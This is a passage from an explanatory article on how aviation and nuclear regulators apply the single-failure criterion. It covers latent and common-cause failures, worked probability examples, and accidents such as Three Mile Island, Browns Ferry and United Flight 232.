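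A table like this usually contains only the dominant failure modes. The FAA warns that an applicant may need to look for more obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault. Engineers cannot practically list every way each part of a modern microcircuit could fail. They can instead analyze the circuit's functions and make up for the lost detail with cautious assumptions, for example that every failure mode leads to the condition under study.

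The engineers then draw a fault tree, which works downward from the accident. They write "reverser deploys in flight" at the top and break it down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an early version of the design has no lock. The isolation valve opens by mistake once in 100,000 one-hour flights. The selector valve is in the wrong position on one flight in 1,000, a high figure because the contamination may date from an earlier flight. The probability of deployment is

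10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

The only minimal cut set contains two failures, so the design satisfies the single-failure ban, but the probability of both occurring is ten times the limit. Adding a lock that fails on one flight in 10,000 reduces the probability to 10⁻¹², well within the limit. After the Lauda Air accident, the FAA similarly ordered a third lock for the reverser system, so that an accident would take three failures instead of two.

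Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and engineers have three ways to check this. One is a zonal safety analysis, in which they go through the airplane area by area and look at what is installed close together. In the example, they find that the wires to all three barriers run through one bundle. If the bundle rubs against a bracket until the insulation wears through, a live wire could energize the other circuits, opening the isolation valve, moving the selector valve and releasing the lock.

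Suppose this would happen once in ten billion flight hours. The total probability of deployment is then about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a tenth of the limit. The design still breaks the rule, because damage to one bundle defeats every barrier and so counts as a single failure. Routing the three circuits separately would solve the problem.

In a particular risk analysis, the engineers check whether an event outside the system, such as a fire, a burst tire, leaking fluid or a lightning strike, could defeat several barriers. Common mode analysis covers shared mistakes in specification, manufacture, installation or maintenance, such as a mechanic following the same wrong instruction on both valves. If the engineers find a link in any of these checks, they change the design or add the link to the fault tree and recalculate.

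The applicant submits the results with the source of each failure rate and a justification for each assumption. The applicant may also need ground, flight or simulator tests to confirm the effects of a failure. The analysis can rely on the crew's response if the crew would recognize the problem and could act in time without exceptional skill or strength. However, the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so the applicant does not assign a failure rate to that response. For very simple, conventional installations, the FAA may accept engineering judgment without calculation.

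Air Tech Consulting, commenting on the 2022 proposal, objected to letting manufacturers rely on reliability for thrust reversers. It cited three incidents from the previous year as in-flight deployments. The FAA replied that none was an in-flight deployment. Each was either a false indication or a failure of the primary lock, after which the secondary lock worked as intended and stopped the door after a small movement.

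A reverser deployed in flight on a FedEx MD-11 in June 2023, after the comment period had closed. The manufacturer had shown that the airplane was controllable in some flight conditions and had relied on a reliability analysis for the rest. The FAA pointed out that it had not certified those reversers under the reliability approach, so the event did not directly test the new option. The event is still relevant, and a manufacturer that claims a deployment is extremely improbable should be able to explain why its own design would not fail in the same way.

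### Failures too implausible to assume

The FAA allows a narrow exception to the ban. An applicant may leave out a failure mode if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur. The applicant may also leave out a failure that could happen only alongside an unrelated catastrophe. For example, a reverser lock might shatter if a wing broke off, but the airplane would already be lost.

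The applicant must justify this exception with a physical argument rather than a probability. It might argue, for instance, that no known load or form of decay could make a solid metal pin disappear from its housing. If a low enough probability were sufficient, a manufacturer could exempt any part it calculated to fail less than once in a billion hours, and the single-failure ban would add nothing to the probability limit. The calculation would also rest on a failure rate that testing cannot confirm. Reviewers can challenge a physical argument directly, although experienced people may still agree on it and be wrong.

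Probability does matter when a failure is dangerous only under particular conditions, such as severe icing. The FAA generally exempts such a failure only if those conditions are extremely remote, occurring about once in ten million flight hours or less often, or lie outside the normal flight envelope.

The FAA is more lenient about fire protection in cargo compartments. If a compartment's only suppression system fails and a fire then starts, the airplane may be lost. In limited cases the FAA still accepts a system without a backup, provided that any single failure that disables it is expected no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, the standard for a major condition. The fire in effect counts as one of the two events needed for a catastrophe.

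### Failures that other rules cover

Section 25.1309(b) excludes several failures, usually because another regulation covers them. The FAA's circular and 2024 rule explain most of the exclusions.

| Excluded failure | What applies instead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jam of a flight control surface or pilot control | The applicant assumes that the jam occurs and shows that the airplane can still fly and land safely | Applicants cannot practically calculate the probability of a jam |
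| Single brake failure that lengthens the landing roll | The failure may at most double the braked stopping distance | This limit is safe enough, and circumstances vary too much to predict the outcome or frequency |
| Certain failures of evacuation aids and emergency lighting | Specific design features or reliability demonstrations | Evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine their probability |
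| Engine rotor burst, or an engine case that ruptures or burns through | Separate rules for engines and their installation | Applicants already have to consider these engine failures elsewhere |
| Release of propeller debris | Separate rules for propellers and their installation | Applicants already have to consider this failure elsewhere |

The rule for jams is stricter than the general rule in one way. The exclusion covers controls that stick because of a physical obstruction, such as a loose object, ice or a corroded bearing. The applicant must assume that such a jam will happen, however unlikely it seems. With the control jammed, the combined probability of any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more than one in 1,000.

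Jams immediately before touchdown are an exception, because the pilot may have too little time and altitude to recover and the manufacturer cannot practically demonstrate a recovery. The manufacturer must instead minimize the risk of such jams as far as practical. EASA's text differs slightly and exempts jams from the single-failure ban but not from the probability limit.

An exclusion applies only to the effect it names. If a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also affected the ground spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the airplane after landing, the applicant would have to analyze that failure under section 25.1309(b).

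Engine rotor bursts are the most serious exclusion. The discs inside a jet engine spin so fast that fragments of a broken disc can penetrate the engine case and hit the wing, the cabin or another system. A single failure can therefore cause a catastrophe. The separate engine rule requires design precautions to minimize the hazard, but the manufacturer does not have to show that the airplane would survive every possible burst.

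### Flight 261 and parts that are also structure

Whether the ban applies can also depend on whether a component is classed as a system or a structure, and some components are both. An applicant does not use section 25.1309 to show that the airplane's structure is strong enough, because other parts of the regulations cover strength and fatigue.

On January 31, 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the airplane's pitch (the angle of its nose) after the jackscrew assembly in the tail failed. A jackscrew is a threaded rod that turns in a nut. This one adjusted the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and held it in position. The FAA, citing the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the failure to accelerated wear of a critical part that had not been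 lubricated enough.

The assembly was part of the trim system, which balances the airplane in pitch, and it also carried the load on the stabilizer. If a manufacturer treated the screw and nut purely as structure, it would have to show that they could carry that load and that inspectors would find fatigue cracks or other damage before the parts broke. It would not have to show that the airplane could survive if the connection failed. A part whose loss would be catastrophic could therefore escape the single-failure ban. The structural analysis might also miss wear on the threads if it concentrated on cracks.

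The NTSB recommended that the FAA revise its certification rules so that applicants fully address failures caused by wear and, as far as possible, prevent them from being catastrophic. In response, the FAA issued guidance on assessing wear and made certain maintenance tasks mandatory. When a safety analysis depends on such a task, for example an inspection that detects a part close to wearing out, the manufacturer must now list the task among the airplane's airworthiness limitations. Listing the task gives it more legal force, but mechanics still have to do the work properly, and Flight 261 crashed after inadequate lubrication.

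Under current guidance, the FAA applies section 25.1309, including the single-failure ban, to structural elements within systems, even if they must separately meet the rules on fatigue and damage tolerance. Meeting those rules generally does not justify assuming that a part will not fail, because they do not cover every cause of failure. A manufacturer might therefore add a second load path to hold the stabilizer if the jackscrew's threads gave way.

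The FAA makes an exception for the main structural elements of the landing gear, the horizontal stabilizer surface and other control surfaces, including the flaps and similar devices that increase lift. For these, an applicant may rely on damage tolerance to justify assuming that a single failure will not occur. The exception covers the stabilizer but does not mention the jackscrew that holds it.

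## Hidden failures that leave no margin

A single-failure analysis normally starts with all equipment working. But one of two safeguards may already have failed without anyone noticing. Failure of the other is then enough to cause an accident, even though the minimal cut set contains two failures and the design meets the single-failure criterion.

A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it occurs. Standby equipment is prone to latent failures because it sits idle. Operators soon notice when a pump that runs every day breaks down, but a broken backup pump can go unnoticed until someone tests it or it is needed in an accident.

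The risk depends on how often mechanics test the part. If it fails at a constant rate λ and they test it every T hours, the probability that it has failed unnoticed rises from zero after one test to about λT just before the next, and averages about λT/2. Suppose a backup pump fails once in 100,000 hours of standby. With a yearly test, the chance that it is broken averages about 4 percent and reaches about 8 percent just before the test. With a monthly test, the average falls to about 0.4 percent.

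### Undetectable failures in a reactor

A reactor analysis assumes undetectable failures as well as the single failure. According to Basic and Vrbanic, these include failures in components that nobody tests.

Suppose that either of two relays can start a plant's emergency cooling pumps. The monthly test operates both relays together, so if one is dead, the other still starts the pumps and the result looks normal. An engineer applying the single-failure criterion therefore has to assume that one relay is already dead and take the other as the single failure. The pumps then don't start, so the system fails the criterion despite its spare relay. A third relay would not help, because the same test would miss two dead relays as easily as one. Testing the relays one at a time would reveal a dead relay, so the engineer would no longer have to assume one.

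This method works only for failures that the engineer has thought of. It also leaves out failures that a test can detect but hasn't yet. A backup pump that breaks the day after its monthly test may stay broken for almost a month, yet the analysis counts it as working. For such failures, the plant depends on frequent testing and prompt repair.

The IAEA's standards, as Basic and Vrbanic summarize them, therefore treat testing as part of the design. If operators plan to test safety equipment while the reactor is running, the designer must make this possible without significantly reducing the reliability of the safety function. The operator must also run a surveillance program and evaluate, record and keep the results. If designers cannot make an item as testable as they would like, they must give a robust technical justification and specify an indirect method, such as testing a reference item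 or using a validated calculation. They must also allow for unanticipated failures with conservative margins or other precautions.

### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

A test can also leave equipment in a worse state. At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. These pumps supplied water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Three auxiliary feedwater pumps started automatically, but a closed valve in each of the two supply lines kept water from reaching the steam generators.

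Workers had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. Lights in the control room showed the valves' positions, but the operators did not notice them at first, and a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights. The three auxiliary feedwater pumps worked, but they supplied no water to the plant until about eight minutes into the accident, when an operator found the valves closed and opened them.

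The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the eight-minute loss of water caused by the closed valves added to the operators' confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The core overheated and partly melted mainly because a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Three Mile Island therefore shows how a latent fault can disable a redundant system, but that fault did not destroy the reactor.

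### The gap in the airliner rules

In its 2024 rule, the FAA acknowledged that its existing regulations "do not prevent the certification of an airplane with a latent failure" that could combine with another failure to cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident. The regulations also did not require mandatory inspections for such failures, although manufacturers specified these inspections as industry practice.

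The limit of one in a billion per flight hour still allowed airplanes to fly with no margin, because it applies to an average. Suppose a latent failure is present on one flight in ten and the second failure occurs once in 100 million flight hours. The average probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But on one flight in ten, a single additional failure would cause a catastrophe. The FAA calls the risk on a flight with a known condition of this kind the "specific risk", as opposed to the average risk across all flights of that airplane model.

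The FAA cited the Lauda Air crash, in which the contaminated reverser valve was the latent failure. Investigators of the 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh also identified hazards from a latent failure followed by one more failure. They thought a rudder malfunction had probably started the loss of control.

Reports from airlines supplied some less serious examples:

- a failed fire-extinguisher switch, which could have left the crew unable to control an engine fire;
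- a failed brake in the high-lift system, which moves the flaps and similar surfaces on the wing, where a broken driveshaft could then have caused a loss of control;
- a failed position sensor in a high-lift system, where a failure of the drive could have had the same result.

None of these led to an accident, because the second failure did not occur. The FAA attributed them partly to insufficient design standards and expected more of them if the standards did not change.

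The admission concerns what the regulations required, and practice was often stricter. The FAA said it had already applied most of the proposed criteria to certification projects for 15 years through case-by-case findings. Advisory groups had studied latent failures in engines, flight controls and other systems separately, but their criteria did not match. In 2006 the agency asked for a common standard, which a working group delivered in 2010. Europe adopted it in 2020 and the United States in 2024.

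### Eliminate, shorten, then limit

Section 25.1309(b)(4) now applies to every "significant" latent failure, meaning one that would cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more specific failures or events. The applicant must first eliminate the failure as far as practical. According to the FAA's circular, this means using current technology, such as a reliable monitor that alerts the crew, so that the failure is no longer latent if it happens.

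If eliminating the failure is not practical, the applicant must minimize the time it can go unnoticed. The FAA prefers automatic self-tests, or pilot checks before the first flight of the day, to maintenance inspections at long intervals. The applicant can satisfy the FAA by showing either that the failure cannot stay latent for more than one flight or that its rate multiplied by the exposure time is no more than 1/1000.

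More frequent inspection is not always safer. If mechanics had to take apart a complicated mechanism at the airport gate, they might reassemble it incorrectly. If the applicant shows that meeting the 1/1000 figure is impractical, the FAA therefore allows a longer interval between inspections so that a suitable maintenance facility can do the work. The applicant must still keep the exposure time as short as possible. For a failure that could remain latent for the airplane's whole life, the applicant should assess whether a periodic inspection is needed.

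An applicant can skip the duties in (b)(4) if, with the latent failure present, the system would still meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions and the single-failure ban for catastrophic conditions. Like the reactor method, this option assumes the undetected failure first, but it adds a probability limit.

Paragraph (b)(5) adds stricter conditions when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could be latent for more than one flight. The applicant must show that:

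- adding fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup, is impractical;
- once any one latent failure has occurred, the total probability of the active failures that would complete the catastrophe is remote, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
- for each active failure, the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

The single-failure ban and the limit of one in a billion still apply.

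### How the limits work together

For one latent failure and one active failure, the average probability of catastrophe per flight hour is approximately

P(latent failure present) × rate of the active failure.

If the latent failure has a probability of 1/1000, the active failure can occur no more than about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the active failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the latent failure's probability can be no more than 10⁻⁴. A part with a latent failure rate of once in a million hours must then be checked every 100 hours instead of every 1,000.

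| Probability of latent failure | Active failures per flight hour | Average probability of catastrophe per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: latent failure too likely |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Meets all the limits |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Meets all the limits |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | Fails: average ten times too high |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: active failure too frequent |

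The first and last designs have an acceptable average risk but too little protection on particular flights. In the last design, an airplane with the latent failure would be lost after about 1,000 flight hours on average.

Under the new limits, a flight with a latent failure is still less safe than an ordinary one. In the third design, the risk on such a flight is 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the average limit. The rule allows this because few flights should take off in that condition.

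The working group took both limits largely from existing practice and did not derive them from a target accident rate. According to the FAA, it based the 10⁻⁵ figure on the demonstrated reliability of parts in systems with redundant protection. It reasoned that a stricter limit could force manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. Specialists in flight controls and thrust reversers had found 1/1000 practical, and values in safety analyses very rarely exceeded it.

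The group had recommended a latent-failure probability "on the order of" 1/1000. The FAA and the Canadian regulator dissented because that wording would have made the limit imprecise, and the FAA left out the phrase "on the order of".

### A fault tree that passes the old tests

Appendix D of the FAA's circular applies the limits to a hypothetical system with seven minimal cut sets and 2.5-hour flights. In the table below, A marks an active failure and L a latent one. The probability of each latent failure is its hourly rate multiplied by its exposure time.

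| Cut set | Active failures (rate per hour) | Latent failures (probability) | Combined probability per flight | Result under (b)(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (10⁻⁷) | L1 (4 × 10⁻³) | 10⁻⁹ | Fails |
| 2 | A2 (2 × 10⁻⁵) | L3 (10⁻⁵) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
| 3 | A4 (10⁻⁵) | L3 (10⁻⁵) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
| 4 | A4 (10⁻⁵) | L5 (10⁻⁵) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
| 5 | A2 (2 × 10⁻⁵) and A5 (10⁻⁶) | None | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Not covered: no latent failure |
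| 6 | A3 (6.5 × 10⁻⁷) | L4 (10⁻⁶) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |
| 7 | A2 (2 × 10⁻⁵) | L1 (4 × 10⁻³) and L2 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | 10⁻¹⁰ | Not covered: three failures |

Every cut set contains at least two failures, so the system satisfies the single-failure ban. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is just inside the limit for a catastrophic condition. The design would therefore pass both of the older tests.

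It fails the new ones in two places. L1 has an exposure time of 1,000 hours, so its probability is four times the permitted 1/1000. Checking L1 every 250 hours would bring the probability down to the limit.

L3 has a different problem. It is checked every ten hours and is rarely present, but once it has occurred, either A2 or A4 would cause a catastrophe. A4 alone would just meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the combined rate of A2 and A4 is 3 × 10⁻⁵. (The FAA's table adds the probabilities per flight here and labels them per hour, but the total is too high either way.) Checking L3 every five hours would not help, because the calculation assumes that L3 has already occurred. The designer could instead use more reliable parts to make A2 and A4 less likely, add a backup so that a catastrophe would require a third failure, or have L3 checked before every flight, which would take it outside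 (b)(5).

Cut set 7 shows a limit of the new rule. If L1 and L2 are both present, A2 alone causes the catastrophe, just as one more failure does in the two-failure cases once the latent failure is present. Paragraph (b)(5) does not apply because the combination contains three failures. Under (b)(4), the applicant must still eliminate both latent failures or shorten the time they can stay hidden, but that paragraph sets no numerical limit.

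### Europe's version and the industry's objections

The FAA's 2022 proposal was stricter than the European rule. It would have applied the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure unless the applicant proved that meeting it was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even when an accident needed four or five failures. It warned of redesigns and of the cost of proving to the FAA that the limit was met or that meeting it was impractical. The Brazilian and Canadian regulators and Bombardier also asked the FAA to match Europe by removing the 1/1000 figure.

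The FAA agreed and moved the 1/1000 limit from (b)(4) into its guidance, where meeting it is one acceptable way to comply. This followed the advice of the working group, which had recommended a binding limit only for catastrophes that need two failures. The change also removed a numerical safeguard from combinations of three or more failures, such as cut set 7.

According to the FAA, the two rules still differ in a few ways. The American (b)(4) exempts systems that meet the limits with the latent failure already present. Garmin requested this exemption, and the European text lacks it. The FAA does not expect this difference to matter much because the exemption rests on a conservative assumption. In (b)(5), Europe requires the applicant to show that added "redundancy" is impractical, while the American rule refers to "fault tolerance" because the FAA was concerned that "redundancy" could be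 read as an instruction to install duplicate equipment. Europe also uses "evident failure" where the American rule uses "active failure".

Boeing proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to each latent failure separately. This would have allowed five latent failures that could each combine with the same active failure to have a total probability of up to 5/1000. The FAA instead adopted the European approach, which applies the limit to the sum of the latent failures' probabilities.

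Boeing, Gulfstream and two industry associations also wanted the regulation to accept latent failures according to the probability and severity of the outcome. The FAA left this approach out of the regulation but included it in its guidance for catastrophic conditions. The guidance does not apply the approach to hazardous conditions because the working group had not considered them.

The same companies and associations, along with Garmin, asked the FAA to mandate maintenance tasks only for catastrophic and hazardous conditions. The FAA refused, because a latent failure could also combine with one other failure to cause a major condition. But it added the words "as necessary", since a committee of experts decides which proposed tasks become mandatory.

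Garmin also questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of applying these criteria to systems that had never had to meet them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet the European rule, so a closely matching American one would add little or no cost. This reply addresses the added cost of the American rule, but it does not show that the shared requirements are worth their total cost.

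The new rule applies to new designs and to significant changes to existing ones. For airplanes certified earlier, the FAA can still order inspections or repairs when it learns of a dangerous latent failure, as it did for the fire-extinguisher switch and the high-lift parts.

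## One cause that defeats several safeguards

The calculations for latent failures assume the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, several items fail through one shared cause, such as a fire, a flood or a design mistake. A plant with two pumps may lose both almost as easily as one. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modeling such failures to 1975, when the NRC published its Reactor Safety Study. In March of that year, a fire at an Alabama plant had disabled all the emergency core cooling at one reactor.

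### What "single" means in each industry

Both industries treat a common-cause failure as a single failure, but their definitions differ on how to treat failures when nobody knows whether they share a cause. The nuclear definition in the Code of Federal Regulations counts multiple failures as one if they result from "a single occurrence". The FAA counts any set of failures as one if they "cannot be shown to be independent".

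Suppose two pumps of the same model stand in separate rooms but share a maintenance crew. An engineer suspects that the crew could make the same mistake on both pumps but has no evidence either way. Under the reactor definition, the two pump failures count as one only if someone identifies an occurrence that would disable both pumps. Under the FAA's definition, they count as one until the applicant shows that they are independent. If losing both pumps would be catastrophic, the design does not comply until then.

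Applicants submit the analysis in both industries, but the rules differ on what happens when a question stays open. Under the FAA's definition, doubt counts against the applicant for every system the definition covers. The reactor rules set the burden of proof separately in each criterion. Criterion 5, for example, forbids reactors from sharing important safety equipment unless the applicant shows that sharing will not significantly impair the equipment's function, even if one reactor has an accident while the others are shutting down. Criterion 22 requires the protection system to keep working despite the effects of natural phenomena, maintenance, testing and accidents on its redundant channels, unless the applicant demonstrates that the design is acceptable on some other defined basis.

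No applicant can prove that two pumps share no possible cause of failure. The FAA's guidance makes the task manageable by listing likely sources, including leaking fluid, excessive voltage, a burst pressure vessel, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design, manufacture, operation and maintenance. The applicant also has to consider causes that aren't listed, but one that neither the applicant nor the reviewer thinks of will be missed under both definitions.

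The FAA extends the same reasoning to safeguards. If a shield contains the damage from a failing part, no common cause may defeat both the part and the shield.

### Shared causes covered by other nuclear rules

The introduction to Appendix A still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant equipment as an unfinished subject, at least for the systems that detect trouble and control the chain reaction. IEEE 379, the engineering standard for single-failure analysis, excludes several shared causes of failure from that analysis, including design deficiencies, manufacturing errors and operator errors. It relies instead on equipment qualification, quality assurance, training and procedures to control them.

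The ACRS raised the problem as a general safety concern in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Item C-13*, the committee first asked about identical components that fail under the same conditions. It later added other multiple failures whose consequences and probabilities cannot be predicted with the single-failure criterion. One failure might cause another in a chain, or a faulty sensor might send wrong readings to both the normal controls and the protection system. The NRC divided these cases among separate projects on subjects such as power supplies and interactions between systems, rather than rewriting the criterion to cover them.

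Much of the protection against shared causes therefore comes from other rules.

| Shared cause | American rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood or tsunami | Criterion 2, on natural phenomena |
| Fire | Criterion 3, and detailed fire rules issued in 1980 |
| Steam, heat or a whipping pipe | Criterion 4, on the conditions that equipment must withstand |
| Equipment shared between reactors | Criterion 5 |
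| Fault in equipment used for both control and protection | Criterion 24, on keeping the two separate |
| Control rods that do not enter the core | Criterion 26, and a 1984 rule on failure to shut down |
| Loss of the grid and the plant's emergency generators | A 1988 rule on station blackout |

The last two rows go beyond ordinary single-failure analysis because they start from the loss of a redundant system. In February 1983, two breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically when the protection system signaled a shutdown. Either breaker could have dropped the control rods into the core, but the same kind of part had stuck in both after poor maintenance. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. The 1984 rule required additional equipment that would respond even if the normal shutdown system failed, with a different design so that one defect would be less likely to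 disable both.

The blackout rule similarly requires each plant to be able to cool its core for a set time, often four or eight hours, with the grid and all the emergency diesel generators out of service. A conventional single-failure analysis would have counted one of the two diesels as still working.

### How a shared fraction limits redundancy

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include common causes in a probability calculation. It divides each train's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable every train at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect one train alone. If each train has a failure probability Q, the probability of losing both is approximately

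P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

The first term is the shared cause and the second is the chance of two separate failures. Suppose that each train fails on 1 percent of demands and that a tenth of those failures are shared. Then

P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³.

Treating the trains as independent would give 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, about eleven times too low. The shared cause accounts for more than 90 percent of the total.

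A third train reduces the second term to 0.009³, less than one in a million, but the shared term stays at 0.001. The probability of losing the system therefore falls by only about 7 percent. If the trains were independent, the third one would reduce it a hundredfold. Halving β to 0.05 would help far more than adding the third train, lowering the two-train probability to about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, cite data from American plants in which, on average, about 2 percent of the failure events in a pair of components disable both. For extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's water intake, the figure is about 22 percent. These are shares of events, while β is a share of component failures. An event that disables both components counts as two failures, so the corresponding values of β are about 0.04 and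 0.36.

| Shared fraction β | Probability that two trains fail | Probability that three trains fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.04 (average of all causes) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 (the example above) | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.36 (extreme environmental stress) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |

The table keeps each train's failure probability at 1 percent. It may also understate the benefit of a third train, because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every train, while a real cause may disable only two of three. The alpha-factor method, the subject of the 2026 review, separately estimates how often two, three or more components fail together.

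β also changes with circumstances, which is a more basic difficulty. Wishart and colleagues, who work for EPRI and the manufacturer Westinghouse, argue that analysts should not treat failures from extreme environmental stress as random. Debris that blocks the water intake may both shut down the reactor and disable the pumps needed to cool it, so the analyst should model the pump failures as consequences of the debris. An average β would overstate the risk on an ordinary day and understate it when debris arrives.

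The records of causes are also uncertain. The NRC's database allows one cause for each failure, although most accidents have several. In an example that Wishart and colleagues take from the NRC's guidance, a pump fails in high humidity after steam leaks into the room. The pump was vulnerable because a maintenance crew had not sealed its control cabinet properly. An analyst who records "humidity" as the cause leaves out the maintenance mistake, which could also affect other pumps. The review also found different cause codes for the same failures in different parts of the database.

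For about a quarter of the method's estimates, the plausible upper value is more than twenty times the central one, and for 5 percent, more than 10,000 times. Wishart and colleagues recommend dropping estimates with more than a twentyfold spread and using another method, such as expert judgment. NRC staff and the Idaho National Laboratory have discussed revising their own models, partly because uncertainty could sometimes lead to overestimates. Analysts also have to group components that might fail together, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. They can make the plant look less safe than it is by including too many components in a group, or miss a shared cause by including too few.

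Even with these uncertainties, studies of five American plants found that common causes contributed substantially to the risk of core damage. When the NRC set the common-cause terms in each study to zero, the calculated frequency of core damage fell by 12 percent at Peach Bottom, 59 percent at LaSalle, and about 34 percent on average. The NRC acknowledged that no plant could eliminate all these failures and that the studies did not model every common cause. Except for LaSalle's, the studies covered only accidents that began with events inside the plant, so their figures would not include a large external flood.

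The NRC considered asking plant owners to search for common causes and watch for clusters of failures. If several pumps fail within a few weeks after years without trouble, for example, the timing suggests a shared cause. The NRC estimated that the possible measures would cost up to $1.1 million per reactor, before any repairs. It built a database of common-cause events and sent owners the main lessons, then closed the issue in 1999 without new requirements, partly because owners were already examining their plants and monitoring maintenance under other programs.

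### The cable fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall. One worker held a candle near the opening to see whether moving air would disturb the flame. The flame ignited polyurethane foam in the seal, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building. It burned for about seven hours.

Units 1 and 2 were running at full power. Each had several emergency cooling systems with redundant pumps and power supplies, but cables serving redundant equipment ran through the burning area. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling, even though the pumps were undamaged. The operators released steam until the reactor's pressure was low enough for a pump from the normal water supply to inject water. They kept the water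 above the fuel, and the core did not melt.

A fire that disables both trains is one occurrence, so it already counted as a single failure. Since 1971, Criterion 3 had also called for noncombustible materials wherever practical and for designs that limit the effects of fire. But the criterion didn't specify how far apart redundant cables had to be or how long a barrier had to withstand fire, and the construction permits for Browns Ferry predated it.

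In 1980 the NRC issued Appendix R, a set of detailed fire rules for plants already operating. At least one train of the equipment needed to bring the reactor to hot shutdown had to escape damage from a fire. Where redundant cables shared a fire area outside the containment, owners could meet this requirement in three main ways:

- a barrier between the trains that could withstand fire for three hours;
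- at least 20 feet (about 6 meters) between them, with nothing combustible in the gap and with fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier around one train, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

If none of these was possible, the plant needed a way to shut down without relying on the affected area. Appendix R did not require owners to assume an unrelated failure in the equipment installed for this purpose. The fire therefore took the place of the assumed single failure. Since 2004, the NRC has also allowed owners to use a fire standard based partly on risk analysis.

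### The loss of hydraulic power on Flight 232

On July 19, 1989, the fan disc at the front of the tail engine on United Airlines Flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, broke apart in flight. The airplane had three hydraulic systems to move its flight controls. Each had its own fluid and engine-driven pumps, and the pilots could fly with only one system working. The airplane had no mechanical backup for moving the controls by hand.

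The broken engine tore away parts of the second hydraulic system, and flying debris cut lines of the first and third systems in the horizontal stabilizer. All three systems lost their fluid, and the controls stopped responding. The crew had no written procedure for losing all three systems, because the airline and manufacturer had considered it too unlikely. The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the airplane crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

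The three systems were separate for much of their length, but they converged in the tail because each had to reach the controls there. A calculation that assumes the systems fail independently can miss most of the risk. In an invented example, if each system fails once in 1,000 one-hour flights, the chance of three independent failures on the same flight is one in a billion. If an engine burst also cuts all three once in 100 million flights, the total chance of losing all three is about eleven in a billion, and the engine burst accounts for ten of those.

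Investigators traced the broken disc to a fatigue crack that began at a manufacturing flaw in the titanium and that United's inspectors had missed. The FAA ordered changes to the DC-10 so that a break in the tail would no longer drain the third hydraulic system completely. Rotor bursts remain outside section 25.1309(b) and fall under a separate engine-installation rule. In 1997 the FAA issued fuller guidance on that rule, advising manufacturers to keep critical systems out of the likely paths of debris, or to separate redundant parts so that one fragment cannot destroy them all.

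Even after the manufacturer has taken all practical precautions, the 1997 guidance accepts up to a one-in-20 chance of losing the airplane if a third of a disc breaks away. Preventing the burst therefore remains essential. A 2007 engine rule requires manufacturers to assess how well critical rotating parts would tolerate flaws from materials, manufacture and service.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

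The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors and thirteen emergency diesel generators. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut its connection to the grid. One generator was out for maintenance, but the other twelve supplied power as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high hit the plant, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 meters above sea level.

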